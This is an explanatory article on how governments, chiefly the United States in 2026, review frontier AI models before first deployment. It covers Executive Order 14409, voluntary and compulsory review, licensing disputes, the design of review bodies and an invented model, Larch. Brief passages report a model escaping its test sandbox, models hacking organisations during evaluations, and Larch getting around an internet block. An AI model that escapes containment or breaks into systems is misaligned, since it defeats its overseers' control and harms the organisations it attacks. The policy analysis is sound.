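# State approval of the first deployment of powerful AI: commissions, military officials and engineers

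## What a state launch decision is and who takes part

State approval of powerful AI means that a government takes part in deciding whether a new AI system may go into use. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For years the United States left this decision to the companies. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a shift in mid-2026 from that hands-off approach to active federal involvement, motivated by national security.

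A launch decision settles whether, when, for whom and under what conditions a system is first used. The launch authority is the person or body that must consent to the deployment. A reviewing body (a commission, an agency or a board) examines the system and either advises the launch authority or makes the decision itself. Licensing, also called preclearance, legally requires a developer to get the government's permission before release. Under voluntary review, which is what American federal policy amounted to in 2026, the developer may legally decline the examination.

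First deployment means the first use of a new system outside its development tests. A model usually has several first deployments, including its public release, and they happen on different days with different users and different people in charge.

### The four stages

A new AI model is first used inside the company that developed it. Staff use it to write code or do research on its successor, often well before anyone outside sees it, and the company alone decides whether to allow this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would introduce risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Meanwhile, Anthropic sets its own rules. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models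 to improve safety*. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which is one of the complaints in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critic's newsletter Tech Trenches.

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model before general release, often so that they can fix their own software before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic released a model called Mythos this way in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows a developer to give US federal agencies up to 30 days to review a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with the government. A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold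 set by the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

Reporters have tended to blur which stage of release the 30-day window applies to. Breaking Defense (2026) described it as access before publication, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the legal text ties it to release to the partners. Read literally, the order sets no window for a developer that releases directly to the public.

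By "launch", most people mean public release. Anyone can sign up to use the model or, if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates), download it. The company is the launch authority here too, because the order does not authorise licensing.

Fielding is the first issue of a system to military units for operational use. Defence officials decide whether to field a system, and the most senior of them must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The presidential memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, June 2026) makes it policy that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

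Military use of a model need not come after public use. The same memorandum directs agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which suggests that soldiers have often had to wait longer than civilians.

### Agencies, officers and engineers

An agency can compare models across companies and assess them using classified knowledge of what hostile states are attempting. It learns most of what it knows about any particular model from the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies that join the American review may face probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Agencies want to prevent a disaster, but the executive order also commits them to not stifling the industry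 and gives them no power to stop a launch.

A commission tends to have a broader and vaguer job. President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It began work with a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Separately, the companies plan an independent committee that should first meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). It will judge whether they keep an agreement on internal controls. This falls short of a launch decision, because a company could have excellent controls and still release a model it should have held back.

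Military officials know the mission and the consequences if a system fails in action. They want a tool that works, that arrives soon and that no supplier can take away. They can refuse a system for their own units, and they also have some say over civilian models, because the NSA belongs to the Department of War and its director decides which of those models count as covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency, when one might have expected a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to make it.

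Engineers know the model best because they have watched it fail and can tell a one-off failure from a pattern. They work for developers, government testers and the armed forces, so their aims differ, and some want to release it. Mostly they can only object and hope that someone with authority listens. In September 2026, OpenAI's researchers voiced security concerns about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company, which had the final say, held it back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, that the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

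### Advising, consenting, vetoing and ordering

Advice, consent and veto differ in what happens if the reviewing body stays silent. If the body only advises, the launch authority may ignore its judgement, so silence changes nothing. If the launch needs the body's consent, it cannot go ahead until the body agrees. If the body has a veto, the launch goes ahead unless the body objects, usually by some deadline. The state can also order a developer to do something, whether or not a launch is pending. A suspension order, for example, requires the developer to stop or restrict access to a system already on the market. Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026 after a government directive of this kind.

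Real proposals mix these powers, sometimes in ways that are not clear from their titles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a scheme in which every developer must undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, before release. The evaluator cannot block a release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may ship. This is compulsory advice rather than consent, because the developer does not have to act on the result. An understaffed office might not manage even the advice in time.

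Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government to have the power to "block or deter" a deployment that poses a significant danger of catastrophe. Blocking a deployment means vetoing it or refusing consent, while deterring one could mean much less, such as imposing a fine afterwards.

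A government can also have more control over a launch in practice than the law gives it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it delayed the full public launch at the government's request and gave the authorities details of its first partners (The News International, *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a second-hand account in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). If Altman described the arrangement correctly, the government had a power of approval that no statute or order had given it.

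### Why the first deployment gets special attention

Reviewers have the least evidence when they most need it, because a new model has no operating record and they must judge it on tests. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but could see much less clearly how to test for the danger. He gives this as a reason why early legislation would probably have failed. For a single launch, the same difficulty is a reason to act before good evidence exists, because a reviewer who waits for it may get it only once the model has caused harm.

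Some steps in deploying a model cannot be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy, run and alter them, and the company cannot recall the copies. A rival can also copy a hosted model, though more slowly, through distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. Withdrawing the original would not affect a copy that a rival had already made. The White House memorandum tells agencies to help companies defend themselves against malicious distillation.

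Schedule pressure is also greatest in the weeks before a launch. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is substantial, as Amodei says in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its stock-market filing. Companies have an interest in advertising what they give up by being cautious, but a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches concedes.

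### Why one checkpoint is too few

A review at public release comes too late for some dangers and too early for others. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Test runs come before even the first deployment inside the company, so a review of internal use could also have come too late. Amodei's proposal starts earlier, perhaps for this reason. In Mathur's summary, companies would assess the risks before they begin training, and regulators could block training and internal use as well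 as commercial release.

Models also change after launch. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, five months after the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A reviewer who had approved the June versions would know only a limited amount about the November ones. Someone has to decide how large a change makes a model count as new, and a developer in a hurry will prefer a rule that lets larger changes through without another review.

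### One invented model, four decisions

Suppose an invented company, Ardley, finishes training a model called Larch under the American arrangements of late 2026. Some of the details are guesses, because the White House finalised its framework for voluntary review in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News reported.

In March, Ardley's head of research decides whether 600 of her colleagues may use Larch to write code. She has the company's test results and a memo from two engineers, who saw Larch get around a block on internet access and want a month to find out why. She gives them ten days, then gives the 600 access. Nobody outside Ardley hears of the decision. She or her superiors can withdraw Larch at any time, and no outside body has routine power to make them do so.

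In April, Ardley wants to give Larch to forty banks, hospitals and water companies. It asks the government whether Larch is a covered frontier model, and the Director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to determine that it is. Federal testers spend three weeks with Larch and find that it detects flaws in hospital software faster than the hospitals could repair them. They ask Ardley to drop six organizations from its list. The decision is legally Ardley's, and it drops the six, partly because it hopes to sell to the government. Ardley can cut off any partner's access immediately. The government can ask Ardley to do this, and can order it to if a statute allows.

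The chief executive decides on public release in June. He now has two months of reports from partners, Larch's first operating record, though they come from careful users under contract. The engineers still cannot explain what happened with the internet block. A rival has announced a launch for Tuesday, and he launches on Monday. Ardley can withdraw the service and the government can try to suspend it, but neither could have recovered the weights if he had published them.

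In September an army command wants Larch to sort drone footage in places where the enemy jams communications. This time a defence official decides, based on trials under those conditions, because Larch's civilian record contains almost nothing about them. A weapon that used Larch to choose targets might also need senior review. The army can take Larch out of service, but Ardley cannot, because its contract follows the June memorandum. In October the two engineers trace the fault they saw in March. The repair would materially change the system, so they need the government's approval to install it.

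### What a designer has to settle

Anyone who wants to arrange Larch's year better has to answer these questions, more or less in this order:

1. What legal form does the state's authority take: a request, a contract, a licence, an emergency order?
2. Who sits on the reviewing body, and who appoints them?
3. Which models must it examine, and with what tests?
4. How does an engineer's objection reach the person who decides, without someone softening it on the way?
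5. What must armed forces establish before they first use a system?
6. How does the state grant a release in part, limit it, or take it back?
7. Who can say no in a state-run project, where a government owns or directs the programme and is developer and launch authority at once?
8. Who answers when a launch goes wrong, and to whom?
9. How much support do the American cases of 2026, and the older launches of weapons and spacecraft, give to any of the answers?

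## Choosing the legal form of the state's authority

Ardley dropped six organisations from its list of partners because federal testers asked it to. If the government had relied on company promises, no tester would have seen Larch or asked for the change. A licensing law would have required Ardley to drop the six or keep Larch to itself. If the government could act only after release, it would have had to wait until all forty partners had the model. Governments have tried or are considering each of these arrangements, and they often use more than one at once.

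### Company commitments

The least restrictive arrangement leaves every launch decision with the developer, which promises to make it carefully. The Biden White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) collected such promises from companies, which intended them to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress had not passed a law to replace the commitments.

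In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some commentators call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is the second half of its full title, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* shows. Each company commits to monitoring what its models can do and whether they break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the company's board reads the reports. The Accord does not oblige a company to show a model to the government or to hold back a launch. It also sets no common test and no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it.

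On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet those dates. The companies only "aim" to meet the January date for the board committees.

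Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the Accord and told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the document as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

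Companies can agree on a text like the Accord in weeks, whereas a statute may take years. But a company that intends to break its promise gives up the least by signing. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, but it would normally do so after the launch.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Voluntary review goes further, because government testers use the model. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing office, had review agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a more elaborate scheme alongside these agreements. Much of the argument about American policy depends on the wording of section 3 of the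 order.

The section gives three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They must consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce does not lead the work.

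Under clause (a), these officials must develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the others. Grammatically, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. The order does not name the official who decides whether a particular model has passed it, though presumably that is also the director. Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the benchmark is classified.

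Clause (b) allows a developer to ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether the model is covered. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first of the partners. Under this wording, if Ardley gave the government access to Larch on 1 April, its other partners could have the model on 1 May and the public could have it in June, after the partners had had some time to repair their software. The newspapers wrote more loosely of 30 days before release. On that version, the government's 30 days could last until the public launch, leaving the partners no time to make repairs beforehand. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government only a few days of access still complies with the order.

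Lastly, the developer may choose the trusted partners together with the government, but the order has no rule for resolving disagreements. Legally, the developer would win because it can leave the scheme at any time, but a developer that wants federal contracts might not insist on its choice.

Clause (c) prevents section 3 of the White House order from being read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives developers limited protection, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that felt forced into a "voluntary" review would need to sue under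 some other law.

### The May draft and the August framework

According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due on 21 May to sign a version with a much longer window but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. Little else changed between May and June. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls the signed order "practically the same document" and only a minor win for the industry. He thinks companies still have reason to fear that the voluntary system will become mandatory.

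The officials finished the framework on time, but the White House has not published it, despite a request in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders know its contents only from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. According to her source, nobody has clearly defined either phrase. Companies reportedly submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people who said that the policy does not apply to open-weight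 models, which anybody can download.

Reportedly, a secure environment hosts the model during the review and logs access to it in detail, and the company's own employees have only limited use of the model. Nothing in the order goes this far. If the report is right, a developer that volunteers for review gives up part of its internal deployment for up to a month. This might be the most important thing in the document, because outsiders otherwise have almost no say over internal deployment. It is also among the least certain, since Nolan infers it from a phrase that Axios reported, and "limited" could mean many things.

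Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that were not at the White House briefing on 4 August might have to decide whether to opt in to a scheme whose terms they had not seen.

### Compulsory review, with and without permission

A government can make review compulsory, or nearly so, without requiring permission to launch. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to pass a security review to be eligible for government contracts. A company whose model failed could still release it but would be ineligible for those contracts. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two members of Congress published in June, would require developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Independent verification organisations would audit the developers under the Commerce Department's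 supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The draft also includes a three-year ban on state laws that regulate AI models.

The American AI Security Act comes much closer to licensing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. A developer would give the NSA access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range than the executive order covers. Developers would have to complete this review before a model's first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, so an update like Fable 5.2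 might need a second review.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. A developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, so this power is a time-limited veto, which is weaker than a licence in the strict sense. Ardley would submit Larch on 1 April and wait until 31 May at the latest.

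American drug law used to work similarly. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the examiner who reviewed the 1960 application for thalidomide, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Since Congress changed the rule in 1962, companies have needed explicit approval. Kelsey's case suggests that automatic permission is tolerable if the reviewer can stop the clock when an application is incomplete. Otherwise, a developer could use up the 60 days by answering questions slowly.

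In mid-November, the bill was with the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence, according to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology. Unless the House and Senate pass it unusually quickly, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. Gottheimer was already talking about what he hoped to pass in the next Congress.

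China has had a compulsory check before public launch since August 2023, when its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Filing is nominally registration, and the older rules on recommendation algorithms let providers file shortly after launch. But for chatbots, officials examine the service first, and a provider normally waits to be on the official list before opening to the public. Much of the assessment is about content. The accompanying technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and forbidden political material is high on its list of risks.

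China has put hundreds of AI services through a review before public release, which shows that a country with a fast-moving AI industry can run one. The Chinese rules are less useful to an American legislator as evidence of whether such a review catches dangerous capabilities, because officials designed it chiefly to control what chatbots say. The Measures also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use, and neither do most Western schemes.

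### Powers that begin at release

The European Union imposes duties on developers before release and enforces them mostly afterwards. Its AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to launch.

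Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to repair the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission strong power over a company that sells access to a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that have already been published.

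The United States has no statute written for approving the first deployment of powerful AI. A July 2026 bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In the meantime, officials have relied on export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners.

A state that acts after release can draw on evidence from actual use, and it does not delay the many models that turn out to be harmless. This approach works for damage that develops slowly and stops when someone switches the service off. It works poorly for immediate damage, such as when a model helps someone break into a hospital network on its first day.

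### The dispute over licensing

Some critics think the United States already has licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June export controls showed every developer what it might suffer for refusing a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited launch of GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also sees a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", in a statement that Nolan quotes. Their agreement is telling, but their evidence about OpenAI's motive is circumstantial. OpenAI might have complied out of caution, or to stay on good terms with a large customer, even without the export controls on Anthropic's models.

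If the critics are right, developers bear the burden of a licence without its usual protections. A licensing statute would normally set criteria and a deadline and let companies challenge a refusal in court, but a company that quietly accepts a request has no decision to appeal. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to give the executive the power to restrict models temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional right to overrule the decision.

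Ropes & Gray describes a slower way for a voluntary scheme to become binding. Once most of an industry takes part, courts and customers may come to treat participation as ordinary care. For example, a hospital attacked through an unreviewed model would ask why the developer had skipped a test that all its rivals had taken.

The best argument for open, statutory licensing holds however this administration behaves. A voluntary scheme examines only willing developers, and the worst launch may come from an unwilling one. It also penalises caution, because a company that gives testers a month gives its rivals an extra month to compete. A law that makes every company wait removes this disadvantage. Gottheimer adds that private testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

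*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the idea further by proposing published hazard levels, based on those for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners inside the companies. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because hazard levels are harder to assign to AI models. An engineer can estimate the hazard of a nuclear facility largely from the kind and quantity of radioactive material in it. An AI model has no such inventory, and people who have tested one for weeks can still disagree about what it could do.

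This uncertainty is the main argument for voluntary review. If nobody yet knows which tests predict harm, a statute may lock in the wrong ones, whereas officials can revise a benchmark as soon as they learn something. Developers may also be franker with a tester who cannot stop their launch. The need to revise tests seems to support a flexible statute at least as well as it supports having none, because Congress could require developers to submit to review and let an agency update the tests. The argument about frankness is harder to answer, but it is weaker if developers suspect that other officials could use export controls against them.

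People on both sides worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Licensing has a reputation for encouraging capture, because established firms often welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Voluntary review has had the same problem. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework, according to Nolan's source, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Publishing the threshold would probably help more than changing the legal form. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules long included published figures for encryption, such as key length in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. A company could therefore work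 out for itself whether it needed permission.

The effects on competition depend heavily on who is exempt. Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply its review only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI products, which would spare most start-ups. An exemption can also hurt the firms that receive it. Open-weight developers are exempt from the August framework, but some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that a government appears to have approved. Giving trusted partners early access also affects competition, whether the scheme is voluntary or not, because a bank that gets a powerful model two months before its competitors has an advantage unrelated to security.

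Speech rights are a difficulty particular to the United States, where courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court accepted advance screening of films only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to uphold a ban and bore the burden of proof. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) an appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and held that the government could not require its author to get a licence before posting it online. The court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before any final ruling, so the question remained unsettled.

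Publishing weights looks like publishing code, while selling access to a hosted model looks more like running a service. A licensing law that covered only hosted models might therefore be easier to defend in court, but it would miss releases of weights, which nobody can reverse. A law covering both would have a better chance in court if it were confined to dangerous capabilities and provided for short deadlines and prompt judicial review.

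A review that is called voluntary can still raise a constitutional problem. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that only advised distributors which books it found objectionable, because the advice carried a threat of prosecution. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes in what a model says as a condition of its release. A public statute with a short list of permitted grounds for refusing release would make this harder.

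The most practical objection to licensing is that the agency may lack the capacity to do it. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation would count a company as large once it spent that much a year on computing. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the agency's resources and the companies', because testing a model costs far less than training one. The shortage of people who can do the testing may matter more than the money. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* responds to doubts about capacity mostly by appealing to courage, but it also proposes drawing on the national laboratories and several agencies, which would help a little.

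The automatic permission in the American AI Security Act protects developers from a slow agency, but it does not protect the public. If the NSA had too few testers, a developer might wait 60 days and then launch a model that nobody had properly examined. Licensing would then burden developers without making the public safer. Funding the reviewers before the duty begins would be a sensible precaution.

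### What a delay costs

Developers object to licensing largely because of the wait. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, put the lag of the best open models behind the best closed ones at roughly four months in May 2026. If four months is 120 days, each proposed review period uses up part of a closed developer's lead:

| Review period | Where it comes from | Share of the lead used | Lead remaining |
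|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Request from some industry officials | 12% | 106 days |
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409 | 25% | 90 days |
| 60 days | American AI Security Act, with the full extension | 50% | 60 days |
| 90 days | Draft order of May 2026 | 75% | 30 days |

On these figures, the difference between the May draft and the signed order is large. A developer that waited 90 days would have only a month after launch to sell its model before people could download a comparable one for free.

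The table assumes that each day of review delays the launch by a day. The delay would often be shorter, because a company could use the same weeks to finish its documentation, train its sales staff or run its own safety tests. The order's window also comes before release to trusted partners, and a developer that wanted a partner stage might start it a little earlier.

A second assumption is that open developers advance at the same speed while the closed model waits. They learn partly from released models, by distilling them or seeing what is possible, and they cannot distil a model before its release. Part of the four-month lag therefore probably starts at release, so a delay would hold back open developers too. Even Blaze Media (2026), which fears that a pause would help China overtake the United States, concedes that Chinese development would probably slow if American companies slowed down.

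The four-month gap is also an average over many kinds of task. Open models could be close behind at writing and much further behind at breaking into networks, and only the gap in breaking into networks matters for a cyber review. The table also leaves out any benefit of delay. Hospitals could use the extra 30 days to repair flaws that Larch can find, but they would need to finish before an open model can find those flaws equally well. After that, it would no longer matter much who has permission to use Larch, and the August framework reportedly exempts open models.

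The largest omission is the effect on the next model. Suppose that Ardley finishes a new model every 120 days. If a 30-day review delays only the release to outsiders, Ardley's staff carry on working, and the third model comes out 30 days late, just like the first. If the staff cannot use the model during the review, and work on its successor stops until they can, each cycle takes 150 days and the third model is 90 days late. With a 90-day review, it would be 270 days late. No real laboratory would stop work completely, so the true delay lies between these two cases. A developer should therefore worry less about the 30 days than about the reported limits on what its own employees may do during the review.

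## Appointing the body that reviews a launch

Two officials could read the same test results on Larch and reach opposite decisions if one answers to a president who wants his country to lead in AI and the other to a legislature that fears attacks on hospitals. A government therefore influences later launches when it picks its reviewers, usually before anyone has a particular model in mind.

### Appointment, dismissal and the chair

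If a president appoints the members of the review body and can dismiss them at will, they can start work within days, he will probably listen to them, and voters know whom to blame. But the members also know which answer might get them dismissed. The traditional remedy is a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. The Federal Trade Commission has had such a rule since 1914, yet Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025 without accusing them of either, and his lawyers argued that the Constitution allows it. Whoever designs the review body would therefore be unwise to rely on fixed terms alone.

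A reviewer's past employment can also be a problem. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, an AI researcher, days after he took charge of CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Concern about someone judging his former colleagues' work is reasonable, but a general ban on former AI company employees would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Burns could have recused himself from reviews of Anthropic models, and the office would have kept his expertise for the others.

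The chair decides what the members discuss, when they have discussed it enough and how to word their conclusion. A chair from the department that will use the system understands its purpose and can get the conclusion acted on, but is likely to assume from the start that somebody will use it. A chair from outside can more easily ask whether anyone should use it, but may have trouble reaching the president.

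### Whether engineers vote

If engineers are full members, their colleagues have to outvote them to override their objections, whereas an adviser's objection can be softened or left out of a summary. The argument against giving engineers a vote is that knowing how a model fails does not qualify them to decide how much risk hospitals should bear in exchange for faster drug research. Engineers who work for the developers may also own shares in those companies. One option is to have engineers vote on whether the evidence shows that the safeguards work, and have officials who answer to the public decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

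If engineers only advise, publishing their advice can give it some force. In 1956 a committee of reactor experts told the US Atomic Energy Commission that it lacked the evidence to be confident in a planned fast reactor near Detroit. The commission granted the construction permit anyway and at first kept the experts' report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to report publicly on applications for reactor licences, though the commission could still overrule its advice.

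### Promotion, money, clearances and the reporting line

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Combining the roles made some sense, because a promoter attracts money and talent, and has reason to fear an accident that would hurt the industry. But the commissioners of 1956 badly wanted private companies to build reactors, which gave them a reason to discount the experts' doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate agency.

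A body with no stake in promoting AI still needs money. If its budget is set annually, politicians can punish it for an unwelcome finding. Fees from developers are a steadier source. The Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, though critics complain that it has come to treat the companies as customers. An AI reviewer might have only half a dozen companies paying fees, so it would depend heavily on each one.

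Security clearances let reviewers compare a model's capabilities with those hostile states already have. But clearances take months to obtain, exclude most of the field's many foreign researchers, and limit what reviewers can tell the public afterwards.

A body that reports only to the president can move fast and discuss secrets freely, but the president can suppress its findings. This is harder, though still possible, if the body also reports to the legislature. In 1983 Congress created an independent weapons-testing office in the Pentagon and required its director to report to both the defence secretary and Congress. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website in July 2026, on the grounds that adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses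 from them. The department had also cut the office's staff from 126 to 30 and removed 90 programmes from its oversight.

### The Interim Committee of 1945

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a government appointing a committee that then advised on the first use of a new technology. Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. Early in May he approved a proposal by Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, for a small committee on atomic policy. Its original subjects were wartime secrecy, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. Stimson called it "interim" because he expected Congress to create a permanent commission.

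The Interim Committee had eight members. Stimson chaired it, and his assistant George Harrison, an insurance executive, stood in when he was away. James Byrnes, whom Truman would soon make secretary of state, was the president's personal representative. Ralph Bard came from the Navy Department and William Clayton from the State Department. The other three, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, were scientists or engineers who ran wartime research. All three were full members, but Bush and Conant had overseen the bomb project from its early days and were hardly neutral about it.

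The physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother, formed a scientific panel that advised the committee but was not part of it. All four had leading roles in building the bomb. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed it, and Arthur Compton directed the project's laboratory in Chicago.

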